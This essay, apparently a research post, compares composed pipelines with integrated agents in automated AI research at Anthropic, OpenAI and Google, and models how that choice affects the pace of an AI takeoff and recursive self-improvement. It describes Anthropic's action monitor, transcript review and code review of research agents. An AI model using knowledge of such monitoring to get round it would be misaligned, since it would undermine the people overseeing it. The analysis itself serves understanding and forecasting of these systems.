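A *composed system* uses software to organise many calls to one or more models. Some people argue that such systems lead only until the next model arrives. In February 2026, a composed system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Gemini 3 Deep Think then scored 84.6%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

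Gao and colleagues found the same thing. Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone solved 79.6% of the MBPP problems, compared with 68.2% for the older team. It also beat the older teams on the other two tests the researchers reran.

These cases support the claim about scores, but they are weaker evidence on whether splitting work is useful. The newer systems may run several attempts in parallel and choose among them. If so, the comparison is between two composed systems, because the developer has moved some of the composition inside the product. This kind of composition is closer to running parallel copies than to a pipeline.

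A fair test would put the newer model inside the older composed system. Gao and colleagues did this on MBPP, and the composed system kept a lead of 1.2 points. So the advantage of composed systems may shrink with each new model without disappearing. A composed system can also be worth building if it gives a laboratory several months of better results before the next model is ready. But a research project that needs weeks to build such a system looks less attractive when a new model arrives every few months.

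### A lower cost and a smaller advantage

As AI becomes more capable, coordination can take less time even as splitting the work becomes less worthwhile. A pipeline is faster only if specialists, parallel work and independent checks save more time than the handoffs add. Better models can reduce both the time saved and the time added.

Suppose that in the original loop, a pipeline's specialists save three hours and its handoffs add two and a half, so it finishes in 14.5 hours, half an hour ahead of the integrated agent. Better models then make both the work and the handoffs ten times faster, so the handoffs add only 15 minutes. But a general model can now do nearly everything the specialists did, so they save only ten minutes, and the pipeline finishes five minutes behind the integrated agent.

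The evidence is incomplete on whether stronger models lose less when work is split and whether they gain less from working in teams. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that they lose less, but Kim and colleagues found no such trend. Gao and colleagues' comparison gives clearer evidence that they gain less, but it used short problems. A laboratory could measure both changes by testing Shah's claim over several generations of models and recording the time lost to handoffs separately from the time saved by specialists and checks. If it recorded only which arrangement finished first, it could mistake a smaller need for help for a failure to coordinate.

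## How leading laboratories organise their automated research

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI does. Almost all the figures are self-reported, and neither company was trying to compare pipelines with integrated agents, but readers can still infer from them who assigns the work and who combines the results.

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It rated the work on a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and AL4, the "leads" level, as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a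 solution with nobody involved. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its research at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5, so a person still closely directs most of the work.

The index measures how much people do, not how the agents divide the rest. If a researcher types one prompt and gets a finished experiment back, the task counts as AL4 whether one agent did all of it or an orchestrator passed it through five services. The ratings are also a self-assessment, which Anthropic compiled from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models as raters.

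In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic writes that people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method. Agents run code themselves and can "delegate hours of work to other agents". Such an agent is an integrated agent with subagents. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. These look mostly like parallel copies of an integrated agent, though an unknown share must be helpers.

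The clearest division of roles is in how agents' work is checked. A separate monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of those to people. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

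The action monitor is a service in Drexler's sense, with a very narrow interface that takes in an action and returns permission or refusal. It probably adds little delay. If those 30,000 agents made all billion decisions, each made about 45 an hour. At two seconds a check, which is a guess, the monitor would add a minute and a half to each agent's hour, or 2.5%.

In its best-described research project, which dates from April 2026, Anthropic gave several agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents worked in parallel, and each proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared its findings with the others and tried again.

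Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. That much work would take one agent 33 days without a break, or ten agents just over three. The agents were parallel copies that, like the workers in AIRA2, shared results but did not divide the steps among themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and a single score makes it easy to choose among the agents' methods. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to its production-scale models.

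METR, an outside group, has checked part of this picture. It spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control of the research and that much of the acceleration comes from researchers using the models as assistants. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In most projects, then, a human researcher still does what an orchestrator would do in a fully automated system.

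METR could publish little about how Anthropic organises its automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promises that the company will publish its own analysis.

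### OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), also a self-assessment, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's researchers start agents throughout the day, often several at once, and those agents can start subagents. In mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each member of the organisation. The typical arrangement is therefore a person with a few integrated agents working in parallel. The researcher assigns the work and combines it, and people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

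OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It used the phases to describe what agents do, not as a pipeline with a different agent assigned to each step. Work in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

People still make the decision at the end of each loop, which requires two handoffs, one from the agent to the researcher and one back. In the hypothetical fifteen-hour loop, these handoffs would add an hour, or about 7%, if the researcher were always free to answer.

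Agents need human help more often on longer tasks. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks over the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If interventions occur at random at a steady rate and the typical task in that group is six hours long, agents need help at least once for every nine hours of skilled work, and nearly three times on a task of three working days. OpenAI produced its figures with an automated classifier. They leave out failed tasks, so the true need for help is probably greater.

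Agents have removed some handoffs between people. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers find out why their experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who once had to explain a broken training run to a colleague on the infrastructure team can now ask the agent that wrote the script to investigate. An Anthropic employee describes the same change with some regret, because small favours between colleagues used to create a sense of mutual awareness.

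### Google

Google's best-documented systems divide the work by role more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's do. One of them, MARS, uses specialist agents for each attempt. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the versions to build on. A person supplies the starting program and the scoring rule, and the algorithm then assigns and combines all the work. Google's AI co-scientist, a 2025 system for proposing hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine, has a supervising agent that assigns different specialists to generate, criticise, rank and refine ideas.

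These papers describe particular systems, and none gives a figure comparable to Anthropic's 26%. Google's researchers may well spend most of their day working with a few general agents each, as OpenAI's do.

| Laboratory | Structure | Who assigns the work | Who combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Parallel agents that can delegate, plus separate checking services | Researchers, then agents to their helpers | Researchers, with automated reviewers |
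| OpenAI | Parallel agents with subagents | Researchers, then agents to their subagents | Researchers |
| Google (published systems) | Roles divided among agents or programs | An algorithm or a supervising agent | An automatic score or a supervising agent |

The first two rows are based on the companies' own descriptions. Neither company describes a chain of services that runs the whole research loop. Google's MARS comes closest, but it works on competitions in which people have already set the goal and the scoring.

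### A model and its memory

One sign of an interdependent design is that replacing one part upsets the rest. The ARC Prize Foundation ran something close to a test of this on 3 September, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% in its standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. The same model scored 99.9% in a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. (Context management means deciding what an agent keeps from its history as it works, and in what form.)

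The 37-point gap is much larger than the harness effects that Du and colleagues found with MLExpert. It suggests that a model and the software that manages its memory depend on each other, which favours a company that makes both. Alternatively, OpenAI's features may be better and would help any model. To tell which explanation is right, the foundation would have to run a rival's model with equally good memory software and see whether the gap closed.

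The result concerns one agent's memory, so it is only indirect evidence about dividing a research project among several agents. But writing a handoff note also means choosing what to keep from a history. If that choice matters this much when an agent makes it for its own use, it should matter at least as much when the reader is a different service with a different prompt.

OpenAI found another dependency in July, when it shut down the service that supplied isolated environments for training code after a security incident. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and computation for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows. OpenAI also says that a failure at any part of the research process can "constrain the entire loop".

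The case of Cursor, a code editor whose users can choose among models from several developers, is less clear than it looks. In August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it intended to end the editor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX's AI business makes the rival Grok models.

The Cursor case shows that a supplier can withdraw a part for commercial reasons, which is one reason economists give for firms making important parts themselves. Nobody claims that OpenAI's models had stopped working well in the editor, and Cursor could offer a choice of models because the connection between an editor and a model is fairly standard. A laboratory would run the same risk if it relied on a competitor's model for the analysis step of its pipeline, but not if it used its own models throughout, whether as five services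 or as one agent.

### Parts that already fit together

Other evidence points towards modularity. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common format through which AI applications connect to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A developer can write one connection to a database and use it with many models. This is the kind of fixed interface Christensen had in mind, and much of the traffic between agents and their tools now uses it.

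The protocol specifies the format of a request but not its content. A coding service could send the analysis service a valid message that omits the halved learning rate. The most important messages in a research loop explain what happened and why, and these have no standard form.

Models are also fairly interchangeable within a harness. In Du and colleagues' tests, the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in MLExpert, so its developer did not need to own the harness.

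On 7 August OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, processor allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready that did not depend on Astra, which fits Drexler's description of AI research as loosely coupled at the scale of projects. OpenAI measured only where the processors went, so the figures do not show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

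Laboratories also buy, or at least accept, outside evaluation, and some kinds are easier to hand over than others. ARC Prize published Astra's scores on the day the model launched because the interface was settled in advance, and both sides knew that the test would take a model and return a score. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks and involved interviews and internal data. The people involved had to work out the interface as they went, and METR and Anthropic then had to agree on what METR could publish.

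Anthropic reports that staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that people now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Such delays and capacity limits are what one would expect once code writing has become modular. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, by contrast, the main trouble was wrong or weak conclusions. Anthropic's own comparison of research judgement also gave mixed results. At 129 moments where a researcher had taken a poor turn, an AI judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's proposed next step to the researcher's in 64% of cases. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

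The most direct measure of coordination costs would be the number of training runs that a laboratory repeats because one agent misunderstood another. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but it does not separate out these repeated runs.

### More code and few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

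It is tempting to blame the whole gap on integration, that is, on the work of fitting all the new code together. But a gap of this size could appear without any extra integration work. Suppose coding makes up a fraction *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/2.8).

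This equals 1.3 when *c* is about 0.36. So if coding is a little over a third of the work, a 180% rise in coding gives a 30% rise in releases. The remaining 64% includes integration, but also deciding what to build, testing it and writing the instructions. A programmer working alone would have to do those last three tasks as well.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, and that this shortened the training by 1%. The calculation took only about a twentieth of the total training time, which is enough to explain the difference without any difficulty in joining the new code to the old.

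We can roughly estimate how much of the gap between 30% and 180% integration might explain by supposing that AI had sped up integration as much as coding. If integration was a fifth of the original work, releases would have risen by 56% instead of 30%, closing about a sixth of the gap. If it was half, releases would have risen by about 123%, closing about three fifths. The lead agent in the CooperBench rerun spent roughly half its time on merging, but the features in that test were deliberately paired to touch the same code, so the share in ordinary software is probably lower.

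Some of the extra code may never have been meant for release. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the rest of an engineer's work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the total amount of code only up to a limit, though he gives this as his own opinion and notes that colleagues disagree. On the simple model above, that limit is 1/(1 − *c*) even if coding takes no time, so an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken seven eighths of the working day. Few engineers spend that much of their time writing code, so some of the new code is probably work that nobody would have done before, which can be valuable without increasing the number of releases. Anthropic's examples include more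 than 800 fixes in April for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

The laboratories mention review more than any other part of integration, but not all of it is coordination overhead. Anthropic's staff would still want to read the code if a single agent had written every line, so keeping people in the loop takes reading time under both structures.

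A similar gap appears in the research itself, between the productivity staff report and the progress of the models. Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures cover different periods, and the first comes from informal polls and interviews. People and agents also still need processors to run experiments, however quickly they prepare them. Coordination could explain some of the difference too, but outsiders can't tell how much because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

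## Which structure sets the pace of a takeoff

A laboratory whose research loops are slow can make up for it by running more of them at once. How many more it needs depends on how much the loops repeat one another's work. Suppose that progress per hour is proportional to

*N*^λ / *T*,

where *N* is the number of loops under way at the same time, *T* is the length of each loop in hours, and λ measures how well parallel loops add up. At λ = 1, a hundred loops would make a hundred times as much progress as one. Real loops overlap, because two agents may test the same idea or find two different cures for the same fault, so λ is normally below 1. At λ = 0.5, a hundred loops make only ten times as much progress as one.

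The exponent comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, where it applies to the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from this model.

### Running more loops to catch up

With the invented loop times of 15 hours for an integrated agent and 17.5 for a pipeline, a laboratory that uses pipelines makes 14% less progress per hour than one that runs the same number of loops with integrated agents. To match that pace, it needs (17.5/15)^(1/λ) times as many loops, which is 36% more at λ = 0.5. The last column below covers the worse case, in which nobody notices a misunderstanding between services until the end of the loop and each successful loop takes 22.6 hours.

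| λ | Extra loops needed at 17.5 hours | Extra loops needed at 22.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 127% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 293% |

These numbers and the hours they are based on are illustrative. If the true overhead were 3%, a laboratory with λ at 0.5 would need only 6% more loops.

Few published values of λ exist for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a default of 0.5 for coding labour in its takeoff model, for both people and AI agents. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group says that only some of the model's values are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

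The tests of AIRA2, in which up to eight agents worked on the same Kaggle competition, allow a rough check. Eight agents that shared their results did slightly better in three hours than one agent did in 24, which puts λ at about 1. Eight agents that shared nothing took a day to reach the score that one agent reached in three days. They were three times as fast with eight times the agents, so λ was log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. The difference depends on whether the agents can use one another's results. Both figures come from competitions with a clear score, and a laboratory with thousands of agents on vaguer problems could do much worse.

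Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that any constant λ holds for very large numbers of researchers. If it did, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, a factory that builds robots will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers work on it, because people have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

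Trammell therefore treats useful research effort as the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount that can be used with current tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. Once a laboratory reaches that limit, extra loops add nothing, so it cannot make up for slow loops by running more of them. If both laboratories in the example had processors for 5,000 loops but could coordinate only 1,000, the one with pipelines would stay 14% slower.

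Below the ceiling, a small change in λ can matter more than all the handoffs. With 100 loops, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.533 would make up for the pipeline's entire handoff delay. With 10,000 loops, raising it to 0.517 would be enough. A laboratory with thousands of agents would therefore probably gain more by preventing duplicate projects than by removing handoffs inside each loop.

Trammell points out that copies of one model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory could get diversity by using a varied set of services, but it could also train its integrated agents to differ from one another.

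### When the experiment takes most of the time

By Amdahl's law, the gain from removing handoffs depends on their share of the loop's time. In the invented pipeline, handoffs take 2.5 of the 17.5 hours, so removing them all makes the loop 1.17 times as fast. Better coordination can't speed up the loop more than that, though the limit changes if the other steps take more or less time.

| Training run | Other work | Integrated agent | Pipeline with 2.5 hours of handoffs | Extra time |
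|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 h | 7 h | 87 h | 89.5 h | 3% |
| 8 h | 7 h | 15 h | 17.5 h | 17% |
| 48 min | 7 h | 7.8 h | 10.3 h | 32% |
| 48 min | 42 min | 1.5 h | 4 h | 167% |

In the first row, the experiment takes most of the time, so the choice of structure hardly matters. In the last row, everything except the handoffs is ten times faster. If the handoffs never sped up, the pipeline's loop would always take at least 2.5 hours, however good the models became. If the handoffs also became ten times faster, the overhead would return to 17%.

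Processors can be the limit even when each run is fairly short. Suppose a cluster has room for 100 runs at a time and each run takes eight hours. The cluster then completes 300 runs a day under either structure, provided that the laboratory keeps enough projects going to fill it. That takes about 188 loops under way at once with integrated agents and 219 with pipelines. At λ = 0.5, the pipelines make about 7% less progress, half the loss in the simple model. The loss occurs because, with more loops under way, each new one starts with fewer finished results to learn from, and it would disappear at λ = 1.

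AI researchers who have thought about automation tend to expect limits of this kind. The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* list computation for large experiments, collecting real-world data and the time experiments take as potential bottlenecks. They do not list coordination. Some of the hoped-for gains, such as fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis, would shorten the seven hours of other work in the invented loop. Some algorithms mentioned in the interviews work at large scale but not at small scale, so a laboratory cannot always replace one long run with several short ones.

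### Labour and computation

Economists usually describe this trade-off by giving labour and computation an exponent each. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computation^0.45.

In the hypothetical loop, the pipeline's agents take 9.5 hours to do work that takes an integrated agent seven, so their labour is about 26% less productive. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, this slows research by about 15%.

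Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the exponents from laboratories' spending, because a laboratory that spent optimally would divide its money in proportion to how much each input contributes at the margin. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour exponent of one third, the same handoffs would slow research by only about 10%. The salary estimate is from 2024, before agents did much of the work, and covers the training of particular models, not all research. No laboratory has published what it spends running its own research agents.

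The larger disagreement is about whether labour can replace computation. Fixed exponents imply that it can to some degree, since a team with more labour and the same processors always gets further. If every idea needed a set amount of computation to test, extra labour would add nothing once the processors were full, and handoffs would not slow progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter by studying how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive. The AI Futures Project assumes that labour is a little harder to substitute for computation than fixed exponents imply.

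Depending on which of these views is right, a 17% longer loop could slow research by anything from 15% down to almost nothing.

### A year of compounding

Suppose that early in a takeoff, a laboratory with integrated agents takes three months to produce its next generation of models, and a laboratory with pipelines takes 17% longer, or 3.5 months. The table shows how many generations each laboratory produces in a year, counting an unfinished generation as a fraction.

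| How long each new generation takes | Integrated agents | Pipelines | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 4.0 | 3.4 | 14% |
| 10% less than the last | 4.9 | 4.0 | 18% |
| 20% less than the last | 7.2 | 5.2 | 28% |

These numbers, too, are only illustrative. Stronger feedback widens the gap between the two laboratories after a year, even though the handoffs are the same. However, the pipelines are never more than 17% late. In the last row, the first laboratory reaches its fifth generation after 10.1 months and the second after 11.8. This delay of under two months matters more because each generation now takes so little time.

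A constant overhead also has no effect on whether progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, by analogy with the number of people each infected person infects. If it is above 1, an improvement in one development cycle leads to a larger improvement in the next. The length of the cycle is a separate quantity. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the effect of an improvement doubles in a year if cycles last three months (1.2⁴ = 2.07) and grows by a factor of 1.87 if they last 3.5 months. With a reproduction number of 0.9, the effect fades under either structure, slightly more slowly in the laboratory with longer cycles.

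This would no longer be true if the share of the loop spent on handoffs changed. If everything else sped up but handoffs did not, as in the last row of the Amdahl table, the pipeline's delay would grow with each generation, and the structure could stop a takeoff that would otherwise have continued.

### What takeoff models assume about coordination

According to Trammell, the models that economists and forecasters use include diminishing returns to parallel research, but none includes the technology that makes parallel work possible. As a result, they do not distinguish a laboratory of services from one of integrated agents.

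Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether AI could improve ever faster on a fixed stock of hardware. They expect that soon after AI can do all of AI research, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These would find better algorithms, which would produce better researchers. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. To see which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers working on it. Software efficiency had probably grown faster, which in their model means that progress would accelerate.

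Eth and Davidson's historical figures include the coordination costs of human organisations, so progress will be faster than the figures suggest if a million AI agents coordinate better than people do, and slower if they coordinate worse. Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles in detail. Fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. They think laboratories may get around both, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If they are right, runs will get shorter and the delay from handoffs will take up a larger share of each loop.

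The AI Futures Project puts more weight on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, than on the number of researchers. In its model, AI first takes over coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and then improves itself without people. Further gains in coding matter less over time because research runs short of computation for experiments. The fastest takeoffs usually come from taste alone, when each improvement in AI raises the value of the next experiments by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

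That model represents coordination only as the fixed exponent on parallel coding. It leaves out the possibility that an integrated agent has better taste because it has followed a project from the start. Such an advantage would probably matter more than any saving in hours, because a constant 17% saving moves every generation forward by the same proportion, whereas taste that improves faster with each generation strengthens the feedback itself. Nobody has shown that seeing the whole project gives an agent this advantage, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could see the whole project but still chose their experiments badly.

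METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows why computation becomes so important late in the process. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the laboratory's effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*). That is a factor of ten at 90% automation and a hundred at 99%. When automation advances quickly, the amount of computation per unit of labour falls, so saving labour, including the labour used in handoffs, speeds up research less and less.

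*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine. Better capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, while better efficiency lets a laboratory run more copies on the same hardware. Sustained growth requires both. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, the supply of human researchers limits progress and growth slows. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the number of automated researchers stays the same, which in this model is not enough to sustain exponential growth.

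In those terms, a pipeline with long briefs runs researchers less efficiently because each loop uses more tokens. But a one-time loss of efficiency makes the population of researchers smaller without changing how fast it grows.

### Coordination as its own technology

Trammell proposes treating the ability to coordinate research as something that improves over time, and asking how quickly it improves. He distinguishes three cases.

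If coordination improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than effort grows, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

He thinks AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new agent can start with the same weights and context as existing agents and read their code and logs immediately, without years of training. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers a project can use, but there would still be a limit, and later progress might depend on how fast laboratories could raise it.

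Experiments also have what he calls serial depth, because some computations have to wait for others to finish. More processors let more experiments run at once, but only faster chips or other technical advances shorten each experiment.

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when the extra agents begin to duplicate work. A laboratory could do this with both pipelines and integrated agents. It would then have a λ and a ceiling for each, and could replace the 0.5 with measured figures.

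### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computation for training. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their test is how much further improvement follows from a one-unit gain.

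Suppose a model that scores one unit higher on the index raises the laboratory's research effort by *x*%. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that *x*% more effort yields about *x*% better algorithms. Judging from past data, a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 units to the index. A one-unit gain therefore leads to another full unit only if *x* is at least 1/0.065, or about 15.

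One estimate is that each one-unit rise in a model's score makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per unit over 16 units (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, each unit gained leads to slightly less than 0.6 of another. Because this is less than one, the feedback adds to the progress that people and processors produce but would fade without them.

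Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and several of its inputs could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff judging their own work. But the gain per unit has probably been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate today's feedback. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

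Easier handoffs would not close the gap between 9% and 15%. Suppose better models cut a pipeline's overhead from 17% to 3%, as they could if handoffs became ten times faster along with the rest of the work. Each loop would then be about 13% faster, which at λ = 0.5 is equivalent to about 29% more research effort. Spread over 16 units of the index, this one-time gain adds about 1.6% per unit.

Anthropic also judges the feedback to be limited. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company put AI's contribution "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress and said the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

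Kwa shows how this fits with the eightfold rise in code per engineer. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work can partly replace each other, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, that gives an overall speedup of 1.77. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and Kwa's correction for this leaves researchers about twice as productive as before and the overall speedup between 1.4 and 1.5.

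METR later found a 1.9-fold speedup in benchmark scores at Anthropic, which is close to a doubling but reflects every cause of faster progress. Kwa notes that computation is tripling every year, and by the same formula this alone would multiply the research input by about 1.6 each year. The review and the April statement may therefore both be correct.

### Which constraint binds

Integrated agents are most likely to set the pace where experiments are short, because handoffs then take up the largest share of the loop. Anthropic tests each new model on a task of this kind, in which the model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four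 times as fast. An agent can rewrite, run and time the code very quickly, so briefing another service after every attempt would slow it down badly. Anthropic warns against reading these speedups as gains in real training, because their size depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

Progress of this kind may come in what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 52 times as efficient cuts the total computation to 0.5 + 0.5/52, or about 51% of the original, so training becomes 1.96 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, applied here to algorithms instead of hours, further work on the same process can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Integrated agents could set the pace during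 the spurt, and whatever controls the other process could set it afterwards.

A broad network of services is more likely to set the pace when computation is the scarce input, because getting more of it requires designing chips, making them, building data centres and earning the money to pay for it all. Cunningham and colleagues include these steps in economic feedback loops, in which better AI raises output, output pays for more processors and data, and those improve AI. The steps fall in separate fields, so many specialised systems could work on them at the same time, as Drexler expected.

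The AI Futures Project leaves these fields out of its model, but Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, allows for them in his own estimates. The model gave a 43% chance that going from full coding automation to superintelligence would take less than three years, and he raised this to 60%. His two main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff were the automation of hardware research and the wider economy, and the possibility that laboratories with plentiful labour would choose research that needs less computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower than the software ones, so a network of services would probably set the pace of a takeoff lasting years, but not one lasting months.

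Neither structure sets the pace if a fixed step takes most of the time. Suppose each generation needs three months of research followed by a three-month training run. Pipelines would lengthen the research by 17%, to 3.5 months, but the whole cycle by only 8%, to 6.5 months. A laboratory that started its next round of research during the training run would lose even less time.

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they show any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is here the computation used for training. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms do not help until the laboratory gets more processors, no matter how its agents divide the work. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale than at small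 scale, which is some evidence for this. But that may be only because laboratories were scaling up and so looked for algorithms that suit large scale.

People could also be the slow step, as Anthropic's code-review backlog suggests. Under full automation, the company expects the pace to be set by the supply of computation or by how fast AI finds more efficient algorithms. The supply of computation depends partly on politics. By *The Economist*'s count, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

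## Whether the faster structure would displace the slower one

Even if integrated agents do research faster, laboratories could keep using pipelines. Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* that unified agents would eventually overtake services because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves. Only the first reason applies to today's research agents, which do not set out to improve themselves.

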